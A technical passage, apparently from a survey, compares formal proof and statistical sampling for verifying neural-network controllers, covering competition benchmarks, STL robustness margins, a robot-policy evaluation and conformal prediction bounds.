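Some tools accept only networks with certain activation functions. According to Zarei and colleagues, Verisig, a leading tool in 2020, could not handle ReLU because it required differentiable activation functions, while optimisation-based tools relied on ReLU being piecewise linear. This restriction has eased. In the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, CLIPPER supports all 12 test problems, while two older optimisation-based tools support only 4, mostly because they require ReLU.

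A proof still needs a model of the plant, the disturbances and the sensors, written as equations. For a car that steers by camera, the model must include a description of the image the camera would record in every possible state, which is far harder to write than the equations of motion.

A proof also applies only to the model that the tool analysed, and the verdict can depend on modelling details that look minor. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller moves a pendulum into its required range in time. They assumed, as the benchmark specifies, that the network's command stays constant between control steps. A fourth tool, immrax, let the command change continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps, also found that the specification does not hold.

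### The cost of sampling

The computing time for sampling is the number of runs multiplied by the time it takes to simulate and check one. For a given threshold and confidence level, the number of runs needed depends only on how many violations occur. With a threshold of 0.99, 95% confidence and no violations, a car with two state variables and a robot with hundreds both need 299 runs.

The time needed to evaluate a network grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights, and a detailed physics simulation may take longer still. But doubling the number of weights at most doubles the time a run takes, whereas a few more undecided neurons can double the time a proof takes several times over.

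Sampling doesn't require access to the equations or the network's weights, so a tester can apply it to a simulator or a machine that someone else built. Independent runs can also be done in parallel. With enough computers, 299 runs take little longer than one, although the total computation stays the same. A tester using a sequential method should count parallel runs in the order they started, because runs that crash may finish early, and counting results as they arrive would give those runs too much weight.

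### Is sampling always cheaper?

The usual argument that sampling must take less computation than proof for any large system rests on three premises, each of which holds only under certain conditions: the number of runs doesn't grow with the system, each run takes little computation, and the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with the system's size.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the failure rate the application can tolerate, but not on the system's size. To show with 95% confidence that at most one run in a billion fails, a tester needs about 3 billion runs without a violation. At 0.17 seconds per run, the speed of Zarei and colleagues' magnet simulation, that would take one computer 16 years, or 1,000 computers about six days. Methods that steer sampling towards rare failures can reduce the number of runs.

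Runs take little time or effort in a simulator but much more on a physical machine. If a robot needs one minute to do a task and another to reset, 299 runs take about 10 hours, and the 2,995 runs needed for a threshold of 0.999 take about 100 hours. Someone has to supervise the runs, and a violation may damage the robot.

In the worst case, the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with the size of the system, but in practice size predicts it poorly. In the 2026 competition, the tool JuliaReach proved a cruise controller safe for every starting state in the given set in 0.5 seconds. The magnet simulation completes about three runs in that time. Two tools verified the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, but no tool verified a spacecraft-docking controller with four.

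How a controller is trained also affects how long it takes to verify. The competition includes two controllers for the same navigation task, with networks of the same size. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the standard way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, compared sampling and proof directly on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These tests cover the network alone, without the aircraft. For one network that violates its specification on very few inputs, they report:

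| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NNENUM | a violation exists | 1.6 s |
| Marabou | a violation exists | 167 s |
| 10 million random inputs | violation probability of 0.0000004 | 223 s |
| StarV, exact calculation | violation probability of 0.0000091 | 1,287 s |
| NNV | searches for all violations | 13,740 s |

The fastest proof tool took less time than sampling here. If the violation probability is 0.0000091, a tester needs about 330,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of finding a violation, which would take about 7 seconds at the measured speed. Two other networks violate their specifications on almost every input, so one or two random inputs would usually be enough to find a violation.

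The two probabilities in the table can't both be right for the same input distribution. The exact calculation implies about 91 violations among 10 million inputs, but the sampling estimate corresponds to 4, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. Tran and colleagues warn that sampling may run out of memory when violations are rare. A tester can avoid this by drawing the inputs in batches and keeping only the counts.

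### "Every run" and "almost every run"

Sampling can take less computation than proof, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues describe statistical verification as checking a 1 − δ fraction of a system's behaviours, whereas exhaustive methods check all of them. The remaining fraction δ can contain failures that don't appear in any sampled run.

Suppose a car's starting position is uniform between 0 and 1 and the controller fails only between 0.700 and 0.701. The probability that 299 runs all satisfy the specification is 0.999^299, or about 74%. If they do, the tester can correctly state that the satisfaction probability, which is 0.999, exceeds 0.99, but not that the controller works from every starting position.

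In higher dimensions, sampling can miss a failing region even if it isn't narrow. The quadrotor's starting set varies in six quantities. If failures filled a block a third as wide as the set in each quantity, the block would make up 1/729 of the volume, and 299 uniformly drawn runs would have a 66% chance of missing it.

This matters most when something other than chance selects the conditions. An attacker can look for the failing block, and a warehouse may start its robot from the same awkward corner every morning. In a competition benchmark based on another collision-avoidance system, VerticalCAS, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory, and nobody has assigned probabilities to the choices. Sampling therefore has no satisfaction probability to estimate, whereas a proof can in principle cover every choice. In practice, the participating tools simplified the problem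 by always using either the middle acceleration or the worst one.

One violating run refutes a claim about every run, so a tester searching for a counterexample can choose the starting states that seem most likely to produce one. JuliaReach refuted the specifications of an airplane controller and a double-pendulum controller by starting at the highest permitted value of every varying quantity. Runs chosen this way cannot be used to estimate a pass rate because they are not sampled at random.

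### How large a system proof tools can handle

The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. These are some of its results for three of the tools, with times in seconds:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
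| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The walking robot's network in Zarei and colleagues' experiments has 29 inputs but is within the other two limits. Vision-language-action models are far larger.

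Long sequences of control steps are still a problem for proof tools. In the cart-pole benchmark, a neural network controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which takes 500 passes through the network. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues attribute most tools' difficulty to the high frequency of control steps.

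On the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs appear stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". The specification limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition. Sampling avoids this problem because the monitor only evaluates the condition at each recorded state.

Progress has been uneven. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reported speed-ups of up to tenfold in one year. Between 2025 and 2026, the list of verified and unverified problems hardly changed, although some tools became faster. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

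CLIPPER's developers tested the tool, which appeared in September 2026, on discrete-time versions of these problems. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. It verified the unicycle in 79 seconds, while the two older optimisation-based tools took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. None of the six tools could verify the quadrotor or the docking controller in this setting.

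Proof tools can handle much larger networks outside a control loop. Tran and colleagues verified that VGG16, an image classifier, assigns the same label to one image when up to 3,000 of its pixels each change by at most a thousandth of one brightness level. The verification took 7,709 seconds.

Most competition specifications require only that the system stay in a region, reach one or avoid one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties as current challenges in neural-network verification. A statistical tester can check a system against any STL formula that a monitor can evaluate, however deeply nested.

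### Proofs about probabilities

Like sampling, some formal methods assess the probability that a run satisfies the specification instead of requiring every run to pass. They calculate or bound this probability without sampling error.

ProbStar temporal logic applies to sets of states that carry probabilities. Like STL, it has "always" and "eventually" over bounded windows, but it uses discrete time. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) describes a ProbStar as a set built from normally distributed variables that satisfy linear constraints. The method sends the starting set through the network and the plant, splitting it wherever a ReLU could switch. Each piece keeps its share of the probability, and the satisfaction probability is the total probability of the starting states whose runs satisfy the formula.

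Tran and colleagues report that, for a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, the calculation took 1.8 seconds for 10 time steps, 9.1 seconds for 30 and 29 seconds for 50. An earlier method took 13 seconds for 10 steps and 357 for 50. The new method gives a satisfaction probability of 0.9512, while the earlier one's result is that every run from the starting set satisfies the formula. Presumably, the remaining 4.9% of the probability comes from starting states outside that set. For feedback systems, the new method works only with linear plants and piecewise-linear activation functions.

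Tran also calculates the probability that a cruise controller comes too close to the car ahead within 10 steps and then stays too close for five more. The result is about 3.4 in a billion. Sampling would produce such a run about once in 300 million runs, so calculation is better suited to this case.

The probability is 1.9% for a window of 20 steps but 1.2% for 30. This is odd, since any run that meets the condition within 20 steps also meets it within 30. The drop may occur because the tool cuts the five-step requirement short at the end of the recorded period.

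*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), takes another approach, called STL erosion. It first bounds how far random noise can push a run from the path it would follow without noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance stays below a radius r at every step:

r = √(Ψ · (ε₁n + ε₂ ln(T/δ)))

n is the number of state variables, T is the number of steps, ε₁ and ε₂ are constants, and Ψ measures how much noise accumulates over the run. The method makes the formula stricter by shrinking each goal region and enlarging each obstacle by r. If an ordinary reachability tool then proves that all noise-free runs satisfy the stricter formula, the noisy system satisfies the original one with probability at least 1 − δ.

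The erosion radius r depends on the tolerated failure probability δ only through a logarithm. With T = 100, lowering δ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million increases r by less than 30% but multiplies the number of runs needed for sampling by 10,000. The erosion method may still fail if the larger radius leaves too little of the goal region.

Ma and colleagues tested it on a point mass with four state variables and a vehicle with three, using δ = 0.0001, and both passed. For the vehicle, r was 0.63. An older bound gave 6.91, which was large enough to eliminate both goal regions. A neural network planned the point mass's path in advance, but conventional feedback rules steered both systems, so neither test had a network in the control loop. The method requires a limit on how strongly the system amplifies small differences between states. For the vehicle, they estimated this limit by sampling,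 which leaves a gap in the proof.

They also simulated 100,000 noisy runs of each system and found no violations. Normally, 29,956 runs without a violation are enough to support a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9999 with 95% confidence. But that conclusion holds only for the distribution of starting states and disturbances used in the simulations. The erosion guarantee applies to every starting state in the set and every bounded disturbance, and is probabilistic only over the noise.

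### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state whose existence proves the specification, so there is no need to compute sets step by step. For a requirement to avoid an unsafe region, it can be a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0.01 at every starting state.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any state, the average value of B after one step is no higher than its current value.

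The probability of ever reaching the unsafe region is then at most 0.01 by Ville's inequality, which is also used to construct confidence sequences.

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, extended barrier certificates from avoiding a region to a class of temporal-logic formulas. They break each possible violation into a sequence of moves between regions and use certificates to bound the probability of each move. This avoids dividing the state space into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their case studies have linear and polynomial dynamics.

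The hard part is finding a suitable function. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes training a neural network to act as the certificate. Training uses sampled states, so at first there is evidence for the conditions only at those points. A solver then searches the whole state space for a point where a condition fails, and any such point can be added to the training data. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the certificate is valid everywhere.

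The solver needs all of the system's equations, including those of any learned controller. The specification may hold even if training doesn't produce a valid certificate.

### Combining sampling and proof

Verification tools already use sampling to avoid attempting proofs that would fail. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a full proof only if none of them violates the specification. If a run does violate it, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds, because numerical errors in the simulation could have caused the apparent violation. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues recommend the same order for learned components in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), where formal verification begins only after the search for failures finds nothing more. They add that statistical estimates are needed where proofs can't scale.

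A proof can also reduce the number of runs. Suppose it covers starting states with a total probability of m, and runs drawn only from the remaining states give a lower limit L on their satisfaction probability. The overall satisfaction probability is then at least

m + (1 − m) · L

Suppose a proof shows that the system satisfies the specification under a set of conditions that occurs with probability m = 0.95, and 299 runs sampled from the remaining conditions all satisfy it too. The overall probability of satisfying the specification then exceeds 0.9995 with 95% confidence. Sampling alone would need 5,990 satisfying runs to reach the same bound. The combined method requires that the proof and the runs refer to the same model and that the tester know m.

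The benefit depends on how much of the starting set's volume the proof covers, which can be much less than the width covered in each dimension suggests. JuliaReach verified the docking controller after halving the range of two of its four starting quantities, which leaves a quarter of the volume. If starting states are uniformly distributed, 299 satisfying runs from the rest give a lower limit of 0.9925 on the probability of satisfaction, compared with 0.99 without the proof. CORA's cart-pole proof covers 40% of the width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach's quadrotor proof covers 1% of the width in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume, so it saves no runs.

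When the real system is too complex to prove anything about, a tester can build a simpler model and prove the specification on that. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) does this for autonomous driving, using a surrogate model of how the driving system behaves in a particular traffic scenario. The proof covers every case in the surrogate, but the proved properties hold for the original system only with a probabilistic guarantee, and only in that scenario.

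## Why a pass rate does not say how far a run violated the specification

All the statistical methods described so far turn each run into a 1 or a 0. The best-known objection to them starts from that step:

1. The verdict on a system depends only on which of its runs satisfy the specification.
2. A violating run scores 0, however large the violation is.
3. Two systems whose runs have the same scores therefore get the same verdict, even if their failures are very different.

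Suppose controllers A and B each satisfy a specification in 95 of 100 runs. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.887 to 0.984 for both. Their violating runs miss the specification by these margins:

| Controller | Margins of the five violating runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.03 | −0.018 |
| B | −1.0, −1.5, −2.0, −2.0, −2.5 | −1.8 |

If the margin is the distance in metres by which a robot enters a forbidden zone, controller A's worst run enters the zone by 3 cm and controller B's by 2.5 m. More runs would not separate the controllers by pass rate. If each satisfied the specification in 95,000 of 100,000 runs, the intervals for both pass rates would shrink to about 0.949 to 0.951.

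The argument is valid and its premises describe how the methods work, so only the importance of its conclusion is open to dispute. For a drone that must not touch a power line, the yes/no verdict is most of what an engineer needs. But many limits are round numbers with some allowance built in, so exceeding one by 3 cm may be harmless while exceeding it by 2.5 m is not.

### Computing the margin

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) point out that, for a single run, a yes/no answer to "is x at most c?" treats a value just above c like one far above it. They instead use robustness, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size measures the margin.

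Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, begin with the distance between two signals, which is the largest gap between them at any moment. The "robustness degree" of a satisfying run is its distance from the nearest violating signals. For a violating run, it is minus the distance from the nearest satisfying ones. Since nobody can compute the set of all satisfying signals in general, they also gave recursive rules for an estimate that needs only the run itself. Donzé and Maler restated these rules for STL, in the form that is now standard:

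| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f > 0 | the value of f at t |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| F[a, b] φ | the largest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| G[a, b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a, b] ψ | the largest value, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's lowest robustness from t up to but not including t′ |

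For the mountain-car specification F[0, 4 s] (x > 0.6) ∧ G[0, 4 s] (speed < 1), the predicates have the values x − 0.6 and 1 − speed. The five-point run checked by hand earlier gives:

| t (s) | x − 0.6 | 1 − speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The robustness of "eventually" is the largest value in the second column, 0.1, and the robustness of "always" is the smallest value in the third, also 0.1. The robustness of the run is the smaller of these, 0.1. In the variant where the speed reaches 1.1 at t = 3, the smallest value in the third column is −0.1, so the robustness of the run is also −0.1. If the speed reached 5, the robustness would be −4, and if the car stayed at x = −0.3, the robustness would be −0.9.

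The rule for "until" works the same way. For "speed below 1 until x is above 0.6", the best t′ in the original run is 4 s. At that time x − 0.6 is 0.1, and the lowest earlier value of 1 − speed is also 0.1, so the robustness is again 0.1.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas proved that the estimate is sound, meaning that a run with positive robustness satisfies the formula and a run with negative robustness violates it. The proof starts with the predicates and builds up to the whole formula. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values, which is positive only if both are, and the robustness of an "or" is the larger, which is positive if at least one is. Fainekos and Pappas also proved that if a run has robustness r, any signal that stays within a distance |r| of it at every moment gets the same verdict. For the five-point run, changing every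 position and speed by less than 0.1 would leave the verdict unchanged.

A robustness of exactly 0 is not enough to tell whether a run satisfied the specification. If the car's best position is exactly 0.6, then x > 0.6 and x ≥ 0.6 both have robustness 0, but the run satisfies only the second. Donzé and Maler count 0 as satisfied, which doesn't work for negation. When x ≥ 0.6 has robustness 0, so does its negation, and the two cannot both be true. A tester who derives pass counts from robustness should therefore check any run that scores 0 against the Boolean rules.

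Fainekos and Pappas show that the size of the estimate never exceeds the true distance but can be smaller. Suppose a robot must be in the region where x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, and it stops at x = 3, y = 4. The rules give a robustness of −4, although the nearest permitted point is 5 away in a straight line. In an extreme example of theirs, a signal is constantly 0 and the formula requires it to be, at every moment, either at least 0 or at most 0. No signal can violate this formula, yet the robustness is 0.

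The robustness estimate errs on the safe side for satisfying runs, whose actual safety margin is at least as large as the estimate, but a violating run may have failed by more than the estimate indicates. The estimate is exact for satisfying runs when the formula contains only "and" and "always", with any negations applied directly to predicates.

### The yes/no outcome is the problem, not sampling

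A tester who samples runs can still record the margin of each one. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) compute a robustness value for every sampled run of a learned controller. For a small autonomous racing car, a run that comes within 1 m of a wall has a robustness of 1. They argue that this number is a better measure of quality than a binary verification answer.

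The same simulations can be used to estimate both the pass rate and the robustness. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) ask whether the satisfaction probability is at least 1 − ε, and which interval contains the robustness of a run with probability above 1 − ε. Conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues survey, is one way to put a statistical guarantee on such bounds.

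Scores also make it easier to compare systems. A and B have the same pass count, but each of B's five violations is worse than any of A's five. If the two controllers failed equally badly, a separation this complete, in either direction, would occur with probability 2/252, or 0.8%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparisons of robot policies to non-binary scores and finds that more informative scores reduce the number of trials needed.

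Averaging robustness over all runs can hide how severe the violations are. Suppose every satisfying run of A and B has a robustness of 1. The average over all 100 runs is then 0.95 for A and 0.86 for B, which makes B look only slightly worse. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) also uses conditional averages, which are computed separately over satisfying and violating runs. The average over violating runs is −0.018 for A and −1.8 for B, a hundredfold difference. Cleaveland and colleagues warn that statistical model checking can lead people to look only at average performance when safety depends on the worst runs, and an overall average of robustness has the same weakness.

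### Recovering the margins with several thresholds

A tester can also learn about margins without leaving yes/no tests. The question "is the robustness above c?" has a yes or no answer for each run. For the mountain car, it amounts to checking a shifted specification:

F[0, 4 s] (x > 0.6 + c) ∧ G[0, 4 s] (speed < 1 − c)

A negative c makes the shifted specification more lenient than the original. Repeating the test for several values of c gives the distribution of margins, and using more values gives a finer resolution.

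Suppose the tester of A and B chose five thresholds before the runs. To keep a 5% risk for each controller, a Bonferroni correction allows 1% per threshold. The table gives the number of runs above each threshold, with the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the probability in brackets:

| Robustness above | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 (0.874) | 95 (0.874) |
| −0.05 | 100 (0.955) | 95 (0.874) |
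| −1.2 | 100 (0.955) | 96 (0.888) |
| −1.8 | 100 (0.955) | 97 (0.903) |
| −3 | 100 (0.955) | 100 (0.955) |

The two controllers now get different results in the middle rows, but the statement in each row is weaker. With a single threshold, 100 runs out of 100 would have supported a limit of 0.970 instead of 0.955. The tester also has to fix the thresholds in advance, which is hard without knowing how large the violations will be.

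*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves that a small disturbance can change the satisfaction probability only through runs that were already close to the boundary. If a disturbance never shifts the robustness by more than 0.05, the satisfaction probability can change by at most the probability that a run's robustness lies within 0.05 of zero. At least five of A's 100 runs lie in that band, so slightly recalibrating a sensor or a limit could raise A's pass rate from 95% to 100%, but it would not turn any of B's failures into passes.

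### Does robustness measure what matters?

The rule for "and" compares quantities that may have different units. In the mountain-car formula, it takes the smaller of a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that such a value has no direct physical interpretation, and that their richer logic inherits the problem from STL.

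An example in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) involves a vehicle's speed, which ranges from 0 to 120, and its engine speed, which ranges from 0 to 4,800 revolutions per minute. The formula there requires the speed to stay below 50 *or* the engine to exceed 2,700. Consider a stricter version with "and":

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 5 | 110 |
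| Highest engine speed | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Margins | 45 and −1,700 | −60 and −100 |
| Robustness | −1,700 | −100 |
| Robustness after dividing each margin by its range | −0.35 | −0.50 |

In the original units, run 1 looks 17 times worse. After rescaling, run 2 is worse, because its speed margin now determines the value. Chalupa and colleagues recommend normalising in this way with known operating bounds. This makes the numbers comparable, but someone still has to choose the bounds, which determine how large an engine speed violation counts as equal to a given road speed violation.

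Even with only one predicate, rescaling can change the robustness value. The conditions f > 0 and f³ > 0 are true of the same runs, but cubing changes a margin of −0.1 to −0.001 and a margin of −2 to −8. The verdict and the satisfaction probability don't depend on scaling, which is an advantage of the pass rate. Robustness values from two systems are comparable only if the tester used the same predicates and scaling for both.

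The minimum also depends only on the worst moment. If a car exceeds its speed limit by 0.1 for a tenth of a second in one run and for 4 seconds in another, both runs have a robustness of −0.1. A run with ten such violations gets the same value as a run with one. Violating a second requirement can also leave the robustness unchanged. If a robot enters a forbidden zone by 2 m and also drops its load from 1 m too high, the robustness is −2, just as it would be without the drop.

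### Margins in time and averages

Robustness as defined above also does not account for timing. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with three signals that have to become positive within a time window. The first is positive for most of the window, the second has a short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. If all three reach the same peak, they have the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the third one fail.

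The time robustness of a predicate is how long the predicate has already had its current truth value (the backward-looking value) or how long it will keep it (the forward-looking value). This time is counted as positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine these values across a formula. If a formula's backward-looking value is s, delaying events by less than |s| does not change the verdict. The forward-looking value limits in the same way how much earlier events can happen without changing the verdict.

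Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, give the example of an airbag that has to operate within 10 ms of heavy braking. An airbag that operates after 1 ms and stays open has a backward-looking time robustness of 9 ms, and one that operates after 9.99 ms has 0.01 ms. For a speed limit that must always hold, the same measure gives minus the length of the longest continuous violation. It distinguishes a violation of 0.1 seconds from one of 4 seconds, but it does not measure how far the speed exceeded the limit, and ten short violations get the same value as the longest of them alone. Donzé and Maler combine margins in time and value by computing the time robustness for each possible value margin, which gives a curve instead of a single number.

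Akazaki and Hasuo instead add averaged operators to STL. Their averaged "eventually" takes the best value reached so far at each moment and averages these values over the window. If the airbag signal switches from −1 to 1, an airbag that deploys early scores 0.9 and one that deploys late scores 0.001. Positive and negative scores are kept separate because they could otherwise cancel, and a positive total would no longer prove that the run satisfies the formula. The averaged "always" uses the worst value so far, so a brief violation at the start lowers every later value in the average. An early violation therefore lowers the score more than a late one, and the score does not measure the total duration of violations.

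*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) replaces the minimum and maximum with means of normalised values. When a run violates "always", the score is the average shortfall over the window, with satisfying moments counted as 0. If one of five readings is 0.1 over the limit, the score is −0.02, and if all five are, it is −0.1. The score therefore depends on the duration and frequency of violations, but the depth of the worst one cannot be determined from it, because one reading that is 0.1 over gets the same score as five that are 0.02 over.

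When a run satisfies "always", the score is based on a geometric mean. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), which extends the approach to continuous time, uses this mean because a single moment near violation lowers it noticeably. The score can still be high when a run comes close to violation. Four readings with a margin of 0.5 and one with 0.01 give a score of about 0.39, although a disturbance of just over 0.01 would be enough to cause a violation. The sign of the score still correctly shows whether the run satisfied the specification, but the run may not withstand a disturbance as large as the score.

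Some variants of the robustness score can even have the wrong sign. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) compares several and finds that a smooth approximation of the minimum responds to every part of a formula but is no longer sound. With one common smooth minimum, two requirements that each hold by 0.05 can get a combined score of −0.02. This may be acceptable when optimising a controller, because smooth scores are easier to improve step by step, but in verification it would cause satisfying runs to be counted as violations.

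No single score separates depth, duration, frequency and units. A tester can report several scores, or write the feature that matters into the specification. The magnet experiment described earlier did the latter, with a specification that limited the error accumulated over time.

### SPECOLA

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, October 2026) uses robustness to evaluate vision-language-action models and shows how much a success rate can leave out. The tool connects STL monitors to nine simulators and benchmarks. Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran four policies (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter and π0.5) on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs of each policy on each task. They also ran three policies on a bowl-stacking task from the RoboDojo benchmark, with 25 starting layouts each. For every task, they wrote the benchmark's success criterion as an STL formula.

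Monitoring lengthened the control loop by about 18% on average, mostly because of the time needed to read the simulator's state. Evaluating the formulas took half a millisecond per step, compared with 16 ms for the policy, so computing the margins adds little time once a simulator is running.

In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put a box of chocolate pudding in a basket. VLA-Adapter succeeded in 46 of 50 runs and OpenVLA in 26. The robustness was 0.056 mm for VLA-Adapter's narrowest success and −14.9 mm for OpenVLA's narrowest failure. In both runs, the pudding ended up slightly inside the basket. OpenVLA's worst failure had a robustness of −448.5 mm because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead. Robustness distinguishes OpenVLA's two failures, which a success rate counts equally, but someone had to look at the run to find out about the juice carton.

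Another task requires placing two mugs on two plates, with each mug's centre less than 30 mm from its plate's centre. VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. π0.5's five failures each missed the criterion by less than 4 mm, with both mugs resting on their plates. Mensah and Kress-Gazit conclude that both policies satisfied the written instruction in every run.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the failures. Anyone who wants to certify π0.5 under a wider tolerance should set the new limit before collecting fresh runs. The original difference was weak evidence anyway. Both policies were tested from the same 50 starting conditions. If they were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same policy about 6% of the time.

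The bowl-stacking task shows why a combined score is often too coarse. Success depends on how far the bowls tilt, how well they are aligned and whether the robot's arms return to their starting positions, so the criterion mixes degrees and centimetres. π0.5 succeeded on 19 of 25 layouts, and the benchmark gave all six failures the same partial score, 15 out of 100. Mensah and Kress-Gazit scored each requirement separately, which showed which ones each run violated and avoided comparing degrees with centimetres. In one failed run the bowls were stacked but the arms had not returned, in another the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over, and the other four runs failed in both ways.

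For a task in which the robot turns on a stove, they added a limit of 140 newtons on contact forces, based on a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Nearly every successful run exceeded it while a finger pressed the stove button. The violations included both short peaks and sustained presses, which this limit doesn't distinguish. They therefore wrote a second requirement that the force stay below 280 newtons and, whenever it rises above 140, drop back below that level within half a second.

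| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Successful runs that exceeded 140 N | 42 | 47 |
| Successful runs that violated the second requirement | 15 | 12 |
| of these, with a sustained press | 14 | 9 |
| of these, with only a spike above 280 N | 1 | 3 |

π0.5 has the worse record under the first limit, and OpenVLA-OFT does under the second. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, but the totals clearly change.

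The benchmark also ends a run as soon as the goal condition holds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated the 47 successful two-mug runs of OpenVLA-OFT and let the policy continue for one second after success. The repeated runs matched the recorded ones exactly up to the moment of success. The goal then held for the full second in only 16 of the 47 runs (34%, 95% Clopper–Pearson interval about 21% to 49%). In one run, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it by 26.5 mm.

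A margin measured at the moment of success would not have revealed this, because the goal did hold at that moment. The other 31 runs are not necessarily failures either, since a robot still holding the mug at the first contact may put it down properly two seconds later. Finding out would mean recording longer runs and checking F[0, T] G[0, 1 s] (goal), which requires the goal to hold for a full second starting by a deadline T.

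## Guarantees on the margin

Conformal prediction uses the sorted robustness values of all recorded runs to bound the robustness of the next run. It works for any controller and any distribution of robustness values, provided that the next run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

### A bound from sorted margins

Give each run a score equal to minus its robustness, so that a high score means a bad run. Choose the probability δ with which the bound may fail, sort the K scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at rank

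p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of a new run will be no higher.

Controllers A and B from the previous section each violated the specification in 5 of 100 runs, A by at most 0.03 and B by 1.0 to 2.5. With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, (K + 1)(1 − δ) is 95.95, which rounds up to rank 96. The 95 satisfying runs take ranks 1 to 95, so rank 96 is the mildest violation. A new run therefore has a robustness of at least −0.01 under A and at least −1.0 under B, each with probability at least 95%.

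The guarantee follows from ranking the new score together with the K old ones. All K + 1 scores come independently from one distribution, so every ordering of them is equally likely, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1. Its rank is p or lower with probability p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because of how p was chosen. This happens exactly when the new score does not exceed the p-th smallest old score. Ties can only raise the probability. In the example, p/(K + 1) is 96/101, or 95.05%.

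The argument relies only on all orderings being equally likely, a property called exchangeability, so it holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the size of the neural network.

If K is too small, the rank exceeds K and there is no finite bound. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues give the minimum as K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 runs for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01. With exactly 19 runs at δ = 0.05, the bound is the worst value among them.

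### An average batch and the batch in hand

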